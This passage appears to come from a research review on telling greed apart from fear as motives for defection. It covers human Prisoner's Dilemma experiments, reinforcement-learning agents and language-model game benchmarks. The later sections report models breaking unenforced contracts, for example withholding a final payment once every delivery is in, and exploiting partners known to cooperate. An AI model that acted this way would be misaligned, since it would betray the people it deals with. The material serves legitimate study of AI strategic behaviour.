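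Mifune and colleagues then tested whether people are more afraid of groups. They had 399 students play alone or in groups of three, and expected them to attack groups more often than individuals. Instead, groups facing an individual attacked about twice as often as players in the other combinations. The researchers suggest that groups felt more threatened because they had 1,200 yen to lose between them, or that they wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first. Both explanations involve fear, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

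### Which incentive matters more

Experimenters can compare greed and fear directly by changing T to vary the greed incentive and S to vary the fear incentive. Changing R or P is less informative because it also changes R − P, the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Gächter and colleagues point out this problem in several experiments. In one of them, from 2001, Schmidt and colleagues found similar effects of greed and fear, but they varied R and P, so the benefit of cooperation could account for some of both effects.

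Ahn and colleagues avoided the problem by varying only T and S across four Prisoner's Dilemmas. They found that greed had a larger effect than fear. Their participants played coordination games first, and those who succeeded in them were more likely to cooperate later, especially if they had played with the same partner throughout. Participants also learned the result of each game before playing the next, so their choices may reflect experience as well as payoffs.

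Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, found the opposite. 204 students in Bogotá played 30 rounds each. Most played ten rounds of each of three games, either with a new partner every round or with the same partner throughout.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive | Fear incentive | Cooperation, changing partners | Cooperation, same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
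| Baseline | 900 | 800 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 71% |
| High greed | 1,300 | 800 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 15% | 55% |
| High fear | 900 | 800 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 7% | 57% |

When partners changed, raising the fear incentive by 400 reduced cooperation more than raising the greed incentive by 400. When partners stayed the same, average cooperation was almost equal in the two games, and Mantilla found a difference only after accounting for the partner's previous move. Students' cooperation depended more on whether their partner had just cooperated in the high-fear game than in the high-greed game.

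The high-greed game is also the only one in which a pair earns most by taking turns exploiting each other, because T + S (1,800) exceeds 2R (1,600). A student who defects in it may be trying to start alternating. But few pairs managed to alternate. Even among twelve pairs who played only this game for all 30 rounds, just three alternated for four rounds or more.

The largest of these experiments found no clear effect of fear. Gächter and colleagues used the eight Prisoner's Dilemmas mentioned earlier, which combine two levels each of greed, fear and the benefit of cooperation. In one study, students and online workers played all eight games without learning the results until the end. In the other, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table gives average cooperation rates at the lower and higher level of each measure.

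| Measure | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Fear | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| Benefit of cooperation | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |

Greed reduced cooperation only among people who played several games, and fear had no significant effect in any group. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice temptation more when they can compare it across games, and that fear matters only to people who expect their partner to defect, most of whom want to defect anyway.

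Mantilla's results support the point about comparison. In the first ten rounds, when students had seen only one game, cooperation with changing partners was 19 per cent in the high-greed and high-fear games and 25 per cent in the baseline. In later rounds, these rates fell to 6 and 18 per cent. With the same partner, there was almost no gap at first, but later cooperation was 58 per cent in the high-greed and high-fear games and 80 per cent in the baseline.

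The weak effect of fear in Gächter and colleagues' experiments may be partly due to the payoffs they chose. Between otherwise matching games, they tripled the greed incentive from 100 to 300 but raised the fear incentive by only 64 per cent, from 110 to 180 or from 220 to 360, whereas Mantilla increased both incentives fivefold.

Their percentage measures also don't show that fear changed. As in the two games compared earlier, P − S doubled whenever the benefit of cooperation fell. Some of the effect they attribute to the benefit of cooperation could therefore be due to fear, but probably not much. When the students' other incentives stayed the same, adding 100 to P − S reduced cooperation by about 2 points on average. At that rate, doubling P − S would account for only 2 or 3 of the 10 points in the table.

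A larger change in the fear incentive did increase defection in *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012). Each of 102 men represented a group of three against a rival group. The greed incentive and the benefit of cooperation were always 1, while the man's own fear incentive was either 1 or 5. Men with the larger fear incentive defected significantly more, but their expectations of the rival did not differ significantly. This suggests they were responding to the size of the possible loss rather than to a lower estimate of p. However, some of the men had taken oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and playing against a rival group may make people more distrustful than playing against an individual.

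Combining studies has also given mixed results. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. An index of fear best explained differences in cooperation between games played once, while an index of greed best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that reducing the risk of cooperating is a more promising policy than reducing temptation.

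When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games that people had played once or with changing partners, they found the same effect of fear. But in the 36 games that met both standard conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S), the estimated effect was less than a fifth as large and no longer significant. The smaller sample makes an effect harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why the estimate shrank so much.

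These results don't show that either greed or fear has the larger effect in general. That seems to depend on how much the experimenter changes each incentive, whether players can compare games, and whether they meet the same partner again.

### Measuring beliefs and attitudes

Changing a payoff can also change what players expect of each other. Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate. When the greed incentive was higher, students thought their partner was less likely to cooperate, and this accounted for about a fifth of the incentive's effect on their own cooperation. That estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both beliefs and choices. Both players in these games face the same temptation, so a player who sees T rise has reason to worry that the partner will defect, and may defect out of fear as a result.

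Engel and Zhurakhovska, whose 2016 experiment Gächter and colleagues also discuss, measured several possible motives in the same people. They had 96 students play eleven versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma that differed only in P, then took four measurements:

- **Beliefs:** students guessed how many of the 24 people in their session would cooperate.
- **Loss aversion:** a test measured how much more weight they gave to losses than to gains.
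- **Risk aversion:** they chose between lotteries.
- **Generosity:** they chose between an equal split with another person and a gamble that could bring them more but left the other person with nothing.

Students who expected more cooperation cooperated more. Generosity, loss aversion and risk aversion did not predict cooperation individually. Generosity became significant when the analysis included all four measures. Loss aversion and risk aversion became significant only when the analysis also let the effect of each depend on the other. Engel and Zhurakhovska explain that students who were more averse to losses tended to be less averse to risk, so each attitude hid the effect of the other.

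The generosity measure was meant to capture greed, but surprisingly, more generous students cooperated less. Engel and Zhurakhovska suggest that people who dislike having more than others also dislike having less, and that defecting protects them from being exploited. If so, the generosity measure partly captured fear.

The experiment gives good reason to measure several motives at once, but the particular effects it found are less certain. The sample was small for so many related measures, and effects that appear only in certain combinations may not replicate. Gächter and colleagues note that raising P both increased the fear incentive and reduced the benefit of cooperation, so the design can't separate these two influences.

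Other researchers ask people for their reasons. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), 398 students played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game with unequal payoffs. After choosing, but before learning the other side's choice, they rated how much various reasons had mattered to them. Defecting correlated with wanting to maximise their own earnings (0.51), wanting to earn more than the other side (0.43) and distrust (0.37).

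The desire to maximise earnings doesn't distinguish greed from fear, because defecting earns more whether the partner cooperates or defects. Wildschut and Insko treat the desire to earn more than the other side as greed, but this differs from wanting to gain T − R. As in the earlier Stag Hunt example, a player who wants to finish ahead will defect even when the greed incentive is negative.

Of the students who had more control over the payoffs than the other side, 80 per cent defected, compared with 65 per cent of those who had less. In the questionnaire, the students with more control were keener to win but not significantly more distrustful. This suggests that greed, in the sense of wanting to win, explains the difference better than fear does. But the evidence is correlational, and people who have just defected may choose reasons that justify defecting.

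### Adding a way out

Psychologists developed a three-choice game while studying why groups compete more than individuals do. *Beyond the Group Mind*, by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive. Groups may distrust each other more (fear), or people may find it easier to be selfish as part of a group (greed). Both explanations predict more defection in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

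The three-choice game adds the option to withdraw. Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that withdrawing gives a player 2 whatever the partner does. Withdrawing suits a fearful player, because someone who is sure the partner will defect does best by taking the 2, when defecting would give only 1. Defecting suits a greedy player, because someone who is sure the partner will cooperate gets the most, 5, by defecting.

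Defecting earns 1 + 4p on average, so withdrawing is better if p is below 1/4. The pessimist from the earlier example, who puts p at 0.1, would withdraw, while the optimist, who puts it at 0.9, would still defect. The extra choice separates two agents that behaved identically in the original game.

In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues tested how people respond to a more or less trustworthy opponent in a game where they could cooperate, compete or withdraw. The opponent's trustworthiness affected how often groups and individuals cooperated, but had no significant effect on how often they competed. Most of the change in cooperation must therefore have been matched by an opposite change in withdrawal. This would be expected if distrust makes people seek safety, while those who compete do so for other reasons.

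Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1995), in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, used the design to test whether the anonymity of being in a group encourages greed. In some sessions but not others, members of the other group would learn how each person had voted. If anonymity does encourage greed, people should compete less when the other group can see their votes.

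Defecting in a three-choice game still doesn't prove greed. With the payoffs above, a player who puts p at 0.3 defects, because they expect 2.2 from defecting and 2 from withdrawing. Of the 1.3 this player expects to gain by defecting rather than cooperating, 0.6 comes from greed and 0.7 from fear. The design works best for players with strong expectations about what the other player will do. The value of p above which a player defects rather than withdraws depends on the payoff for withdrawing.

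A player may also compete because the group expects it. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested this with 236 women in a two-choice Prisoner's Dilemma. Of those playing as group members, 50 per cent competed when they expected to discuss their choice with the group afterwards, and 26 per cent when their choice was private. A similar expectation made little difference to those playing as individuals (14 and 17 per cent). The extra competition seems to come from pressure to favour one's own group, which is neither greed nor fear. The same pressure could lead a group member to compete when a third choice is available.

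### What the experiments assume about people

All these designs assume that participants understand the payoffs, and most experimenters check that they do. Gächter and colleagues asked eight questions about each game and let participants continue only after answering them correctly. Wildschut and Insko gave students a short quiz and corrected their mistakes. De Dreu and colleagues excluded three men who got all six comprehension questions wrong. Researchers can't give such a quiz to most reinforcement-learning agents.

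People who understand the payoffs can still choose inconsistently. Among participants who played all eight of Gächter and colleagues' games, about a third had at least one pair of matching games in which they cooperated when temptation was higher but defected when it was lower. The equivalent figures for fear were 37 per cent of students and 43 per cent of online workers. This inconsistency makes small effects harder to detect, and Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the weak results for fear among online workers.

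Experiments that vary the payoffs also assume that monetary payoffs reflect what people value. For someone who cares about fairness or the partner's earnings, a change in T or S may affect more than greed or fear. Measuring attitudes separately helps only if they are consistent across tasks. For example, a person who avoids risky lotteries may still trust a stranger.

Finally, explanations based on beliefs assume that people use the payoffs to predict what their partner will do. In Gächter and colleagues' one-game study, the two choices were labelled A and B, and which one meant cooperating varied at random. Most participants expected their partner to choose A, whatever the payoffs were.

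## Testing a trained agent by changing its partner or its payoffs

Experimenters can test people by changing the payoffs because people can read them. A language model can also read the payoffs in its prompt, but most reinforcement-learning agents never observe theirs. Experimenters therefore have to establish what an agent can observe before testing it for greed and fear.

### Frozen and retrained agents

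As in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, a frozen policy can't respond to new payoffs if its observations don't include them. If researchers made every apple in Gathering worth −1, a frozen agent would keep collecting apples and firing at its rival.

This lack of response is not evidence of habit, because a policy that carefully tracked its rival's behaviour could not detect the new reward either, and so would not respond to it. A frozen policy can respond to new payoffs if it receives its latest reward as an input, or if it was trained on many games with the payoffs visible to it.

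Researchers could instead retrain the agent with the new reward. This tests whether the learning algorithm would still produce defectors if, for example, the greed incentive were gone, but because retraining produces a new policy, it doesn't show why the old one defected.

Researchers can test a frozen policy by changing what it observes. In Gathering, they could replace the rival with a scripted one that never fires, or with one that fires whenever it has a clear shot. A policy that fires to get more apples should fire at the peaceful rival too, while one that fires to protect itself should fire mostly at the aggressive rival. A policy that fires at anything in view will fire at both alike.

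Two problems can spoil this test. A policy with no memory can respond only to what is in view now, not to a shot its rival fired ten steps ago. A scripted rival may also move in ways that did not occur in the policy's training, so a failure to respond may reflect unfamiliar behaviour. Using trained rivals from separate runs, some more aggressive than others, reduces the second problem.

### An early retraining experiment

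*Adaptive Mechanism Design* provides an example of retraining. It set greed and fear as separate parameters in three games, and two agents learned each game over 4,000 episodes. Each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of cooperating, which started at 25 per cent.

In some runs, a third program, called the planning agent, could reward or punish the players after seeing their moves. It learned to do this in ways that made them cooperate. The researchers then switched it off and let the players keep learning for another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each stage, averaged over ten runs.

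| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed incentive | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fear incentive | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Without the planning agent | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planning agent | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The players ended up defecting in the Stag Hunt before the planning agent arrived and cooperating after it left, although the payoffs were the same. By the formula for the expected gain from defecting, a player who defects gains 0.5 on average against a partner that cooperates 25 per cent of the time, but loses 0.98 against one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. The fear incentive explains why training led to defection when cooperation started low.

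In Chicken, the low figure without the planning agent reflects games in which usually one player exploited the other, rather than both defecting. This is what one would expect in a game with greed and no fear. The two players' payoffs added up to 5.44 on average, close to the 5.5 that a pair earns when one defects and the other cooperates, and well above the 2 it earns when both defect.

These results are about the learning process. The policy has no inputs, so a frozen copy would cooperate at the same rate in all three games and with any partner. Nothing in the policy could count as fear, because it cannot predict exploitation by a partner.

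### What each explanation predicts

With a language model, researchers can change both the payoffs and the partner. The most useful change is to remove uncertainty about the partner, for example by stating in the prompt that it has already chosen to cooperate. This sets p to 1, so the agent's gain from defecting depends only on the greed incentive, T − R. Stating that the partner has chosen to defect sets p to 0 and leaves only the fear incentive, P − S.

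The table shows what five kinds of agent would do in the three standard games, where C means cooperate and D means defect. We assume that an agent motivated only by greed or only by fear cooperates whenever that motive gives it no reason to defect.

| What makes the agent defect | Stag Hunt, partner cooperates | Stag Hunt, partner defects | Chicken, partner cooperates | Chicken, partner defects | Prisoner's Dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma, partner defects |
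|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed alone | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Fear alone | C | D | C | C | C | D |
| Both (it maximises its own payoff) | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Wanting to finish ahead | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Habit | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The last three agents all defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the partner does, so that game alone cannot distinguish them. The game is even less informative if the partner's move is unknown, because an agent with only greed or only fear may also defect. The Stag Hunt and Chicken are more useful because a payoff-maximising agent should match its partner's move in the Stag Hunt and do the opposite in Chicken.

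A competitive agent, meaning one that tries to score more than its partner, looks the same as a habitual defector in all six cases. A game with T = 1, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 2 would separate them. In that game, an agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 1 point behind its partner, and one that cooperates with a defector finishes 1 point ahead. The competitive agent should therefore cooperate, while the habitual defector still defects.

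Suppose researchers test three language models 100 times in each situation and obtain these defection rates, which are invented for illustration:

| | Stag Hunt, partner cooperates | Stag Hunt, partner defects | Chicken, partner cooperates | Chicken, partner defects | Prisoner's Dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 91% | 88% | 7% | 93% | 95% |
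| Model 2 | 6% | 89% | 12% | 5% | 15% | 92% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The response to greed is the difference between how often a model defects against a cooperator in Chicken, where defecting raises its payoff, and in the Stag Hunt, where it doesn't. This difference is 84 points for Model 1, 6 for Model 2 and 1 for Model 3. The response to fear is the difference between how often a model defects against a defector in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken. This is 84 points for Models 1 and 2 and 5 for Model 3. With 100 trials in each situation, the standard error of the small differences is about 4 points, so they could easily be due to chance.

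Model 1 responds to both incentives, Model 2 only to fear, and Model 3 to neither. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Models 1 and 3 would have looked almost identical.

All four payoffs differ between Chicken and the Stag Hunt, so differences in the agent's behaviour between the two games could have a cause other than greed or fear. A cleaner test keeps R at 3 and P at 1. To test greed, the researcher uses a partner that always cooperates and raises T from 2 to 4, which moves the greed incentive from −1 to 1. To test fear, the researcher uses a partner that always defects and lowers S from 2 to 0, which moves the fear incentive from −1 to 1.

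Model 2 might instead be cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to return a favour to a partner that chose to cooperate, when it would otherwise have defected out of greed. Telling the model that a random device picked the partner's move would remove this reason to cooperate.

### Would it defect if the outcome were guaranteed?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea behind these tests to define intention. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who carries an umbrella to stay dry would leave it at home if they were certain to stay dry, but someone who uses it as a walking stick would still take it.

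A greedy agent defects to get the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. A researcher can let it get the same amount by cooperating by raising R to equal T. A fearful agent defects to avoid the sucker's payoff, and a researcher can guarantee that it avoids this payoff by raising S to equal P. The money-back guarantee in experiments on people works the same way.

Guaranteeing one outcome may not change the behaviour of an agent with two reasons to defect. For example, the optimist in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma would still gain 0.1 by defecting without the greed incentive. Charging a small fee for defecting solves this. The table shows the expected gain from defecting with a fee of 0.3.

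| | Optimist (p = 0.9) | Pessimist (p = 0.1) | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee only | 1.6, defects | 0.8, defects | Defects |
| Fee, with the gain from greed guaranteed (R = 5) | −0.2, cooperates | 0.6, defects | Defects |
| Fee, with the saving from fear guaranteed (S = 1) | 1.5, defects | −0.1, cooperates | Defects |

This test identifies the motive without anyone telling the agent what its partner will do, but it works only if the agent's belief about its partner's behaviour stays the same. Only the agent's own payoffs should therefore change, because if the partner's payoffs changed too, the agent might reasonably expect it to behave differently.

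The same idea applies to a frozen policy that can't observe its payoffs. In Gathering, researchers could put the rival behind a wall, in view but unable to reach the apples. The agent can then collect all the apples without firing. If it still fires, it is probably not firing to get them, provided that it learned in training what walls do.

### Language models that don't know their partner's move

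Most published tests of language models do not tell the model its partner's move. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of scenarios, with 1,535 written around risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides.

The table shows how often a model's two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that outcome is mutual cooperation. In Chicken, outcomes where only one side gives way sometimes count as well.

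| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% | 85% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

DeepSeek V3.2 behaved roughly like a payoff-maximiser that expects its partner to defect. Such an agent should cooperate in Chicken and defect in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen3 8B behaved more like a payoff-maximiser that expects its partner to cooperate, which should cooperate in Stag Hunt and defect in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If these descriptions are right, DeepSeek's defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes mostly from fear and Qwen's mostly from greed.

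But the data fit other explanations. An agent that always avoids the worst possible outcome, whatever it expects, would also make DeepSeek's choices. The figures for pairs also overstate how often each player defects. If DeepSeek's two sides cooperated independently and at the same rate, 26 per cent joint success in the Stag Hunt would mean each cooperated about half the time.

Claude 4.5 Opus fits neither description. It reached mutual cooperation more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, although both games have a fear incentive and the Prisoner's Dilemma adds a greed incentive. Something other than these incentives must have influenced its choices, perhaps the stories. Cobben and colleagues found that the presentation affected many models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the average success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points.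 With only the payoffs and no stories, models defected in about 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Models may also recognise this game from their training data.

One result comes close to a test with a known partner. When the prompt for Chicken told models that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight. Both sides received this assurance, so crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent when it came as a message and to 38 per cent when it came as a contract. Fear can't explain driving straight here, because a model that expects the other side to swerve has nothing to fear from swerving too. This comparison therefore points to greed, although the benchmark as a whole cannot separate greed from fear.

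In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas. When the models played once, with no arrangements to encourage cooperation, all the recent ones defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 per cent of the time.

These results provide no evidence about greed or fear in two of the four games. The greed and fear incentives are both 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and both 0.5 in the public goods game, so an agent gains the same amount by defecting whatever it expects others to do.

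The trust game is more informative because its two players have different incentives. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

| | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive | Fear incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Partner | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

As in Kuwabara's Fear-of-Greed Dilemma, the investor gains nothing by holding back from a partner who shares, but has good reason to expect a self-interested partner to keep everything. An investor that holds back is therefore not acting on the greed incentive. It may fear exploitation, but it could also be trying not to finish behind its partner, or defecting out of habit. Telling the investor that its partner will share would help distinguish fear from the other two explanations, because only a fearful investor should then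 invest.

Tewolde and colleagues also used a Stag Hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag. Greed can't explain this either. The researchers interpret it as difficulty finding the better of two stable outcomes, but a player that understood the game perfectly would also fail to hunt the stag if it doubted its partner.

### When retaliation looks like fear

Playing several rounds with the same partner gives an agent evidence about what to expect, but it also adds reasons to defect. An agent that defects after its partner has defected may be protecting itself from another defection, punishing the partner, or copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat, a rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, defects in every round after the first if the partner always defects, and an agent defecting out of fear could make the same moves.

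Chicken can separate fear from retaliation. If the partner has just defected and is certain to do so again, a self-protecting agent should swerve, while a retaliating one should drive on. In the Stag Hunt, a researcher can announce after the partner's defection that the next round is the last and that the partner will cooperate. An agent driven only by fear should now cooperate, but a retaliating one should still defect.

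Repeating the game can also hide an agent's greed. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent facing tit-for-tat earns 14 by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32, the most possible, by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. A greedy agent that plans ahead will therefore cooperate until the last round.

Both problems affect *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models in 38 games. The models were told how many rounds they would play, and some of their partners were scripted to always cooperate or always defect. The table combines results from all partners and from ten cooperation games, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas.

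| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to its partner. That fits a habit of defecting, but it also fits an agent that maximises its payoff one round at a time, since in each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma defecting earns a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

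Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. Affonso interprets this as building a reputation and then exploiting it, which would be greed. But fear could also explain it, if the model predicted that even a partner that had always cooperated might defect in the last round. To rule out fear, the prompt would have to reveal the partner's move in that round.

The strongest Claude models cooperated in every round of a standard Prisoner's Dilemma when their partner always cooperated, but much less often when it always defected. This is consistent with fear without greed, because the models passed up a guaranteed gain from exploiting the cooperative partner, and also with tit-for-tat. Each of these models played only one game against each scripted partner.

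Changing an agent's partner every round rules out personal revenge as a reason for defecting, because the new partner's earlier defections were against others. Tewolde and colleagues did this in another part of their experiments and showed each model its new partner's record. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Fear can explain this, but so can a general tendency to punish defectors.

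The models in this experiment also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. An agent driven only by fear should do the opposite, because a partner with a record of cooperation is less likely to exploit it. Greed could explain the pattern, but so could a general decline in cooperation after the first round.

### Changes in payoffs that should and should not matter

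Affonso's games include the payoff changes needed to separate greed from fear. Three of the Prisoner's Dilemmas differ only in T, which is 5, 6 or 7, so the greed incentive rises from 2 to 4 while the fear incentive stays at 1. Two Stag Hunts have the same greed incentive, −1, but fear incentives of 2 and 3. The published cooperation rates combine the games, which hides any effect of these differences, but the full data are public, so other researchers could compare the games one by one.

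Such comparisons need a control because models also respond when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. This scaling changes greed and fear by the same factor, so the response can't show which of them matters.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of payoff size on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies in a player's moves. The share of players it labelled as always defecting fell from about 39 per cent at the lowest payoffs to 18 per cent at the highest.

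Random error should produce the reverse. If an agent errs less when more is at stake, larger payoffs should make it defect more consistently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Han and colleagues also calculated that, in a simulated population whose members tend to copy more successful players, about 97 per cent would always defect at the highest payoffs.

They suggest that the models learned to cooperate more at high stakes from human data or from training that rewards helpful behaviour. But when they tested three smaller models on a wider range of payoffs, cooperation was highest in the middle of the range and sometimes fell again at the top. In Qwen3 8B, the share that always defected was 42.5 per cent with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, and 26 to 29 per cent with payoffs multiplied by 100 or 1,000.

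If defection rises when T goes from 5 to 7, the model may be responding to greed or just to larger numbers. To separate the two, a researcher should also test the model with all the original payoffs multiplied by 1.4, which raises T to 7 without changing the normalised incentives. Only the difference between the two effects can count as a response to greed.

### Contracts with a known kind of partner

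*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to separating greed from fear. It uses a catering contract rather than matrix games, with language models acting as the customer or the supplier. The contract runs for eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Nobody enforces it, so either side can stop paying or delivering.

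Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol were instructed to maximise their own utility, and each faced three kinds of scripted partner. One always kept to the contract, another kept to it until the model broke it, and the third never paid or delivered anything.

When paired with the partner that stopped performing only after a breach, models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically paid for most of the contract, waited for the last delivery and then withheld the final payment.

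The timing rules out fear as the reason for withholding that payment. By the last week, the supplier has delivered everything and can no longer exploit the customer. The customer knows this, so p is 1 and, of the two motives, only greed remains. A habit of defecting is also unlikely, because GPT-5.6-Sol kept to the contract in 83 per cent of its turns before any breach by the supplier. A wish to finish ahead of the supplier could still explain the withheld payment.

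When the partner never performed, the models stopped cooperating in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games in which they could respond. Some were slow to stop. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped, while GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing. Stopping is consistent with fear, because it protects a model from further losses, but a retaliating model would also stop.

Suppliers' breaches are harder to interpret. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped. The customer was still paying, so the gain from stopping counts as greed by definition, although most people would call it cutting one's losses. Prices and spoilage also varied at random, and a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed only 55.6 per cent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 93.6 per cent of customers'.

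Sajja and colleagues varied the difficulty of the contracts, giving a supplier that followed the contract anywhere from a 55 to a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling it. Models broke the easier contracts about as often as the harder ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches.

The instruction to maximise utility matters more. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of such breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. Expecting to deal with the same partner again gives a self-interested agent a reason to keep the contract, but the ban does not change the payoffs. A model that stops defecting because of the ban had been acting on the greed incentive only while its instructions allowed it.

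## Defection that learning explains without greed or fear

A trained agent may defect because of how it learned, without pursuing a gain or guarding against a loss. For example, defecting may have been easier to learn than cooperating, or the partner may have behaved erratically during training. A language model may recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer.

### When one strategy is harder to learn

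Leibo and colleagues changed three settings of their learning agents in Gathering, where two agents compete for apples, and in Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt one prey.

| Change to the agent | Effect on defection in Gathering | Effect on defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |

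Network size had opposite effects in the two games because the harder skill is aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it must aim a beam at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without tracking its partner, while hunting together takes coordination. A larger network made the harder skill easier to learn. A wolf with a small network may therefore hunt alone because it never learned to coordinate, and an agent in Gathering may be peaceful only because it aims poorly.

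The agent learns from samples drawn from a store of experience, which holds recent steps of play. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and one million steps. They suggest that more experience of the other agent helps a Gathering agent dodge the beam more than aim it, and gives wolves more chances to learn to hunt together. Both explanations are plausible, but Leibo and colleagues did not measure dodging and aiming separately.

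Changing how much an agent values future rewards changes what it is trained to maximise. Firing at a rival brings apples only later, so a more patient agent has a larger incentive to fire. Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them. This result supports an explanation by incentives, whereas the other two show that defection can change while the incentives stay the same.

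Patience can also encourage cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent remembers both players' last moves. Caring strongly about future rewards helped these agents learn to cooperate, as did a low rate of random exploration and a small learning rate. One likely reason is that a partner with a memory can respond to a defection in the next round. A setting that encourages defection in one game may therefore not do so in another.

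Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their agents corresponds directly to psychological factors such as trust. They write that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", not through conscious deliberation. These statements are hard to reconcile with their description of greed and fear as motivations in Gathering, unless by "motivation" they mean only an incentive.

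### When the training partner was unreliable

Suppose an agent learns the Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and its partner cooperates 40 per cent of the time. Cooperating earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent learns to defect. Researchers then freeze its policy and give it a partner that always cooperates. If nothing in its observations reveals the change, the agent keeps defecting and earns 3 per round, although it would earn 4 by cooperating.

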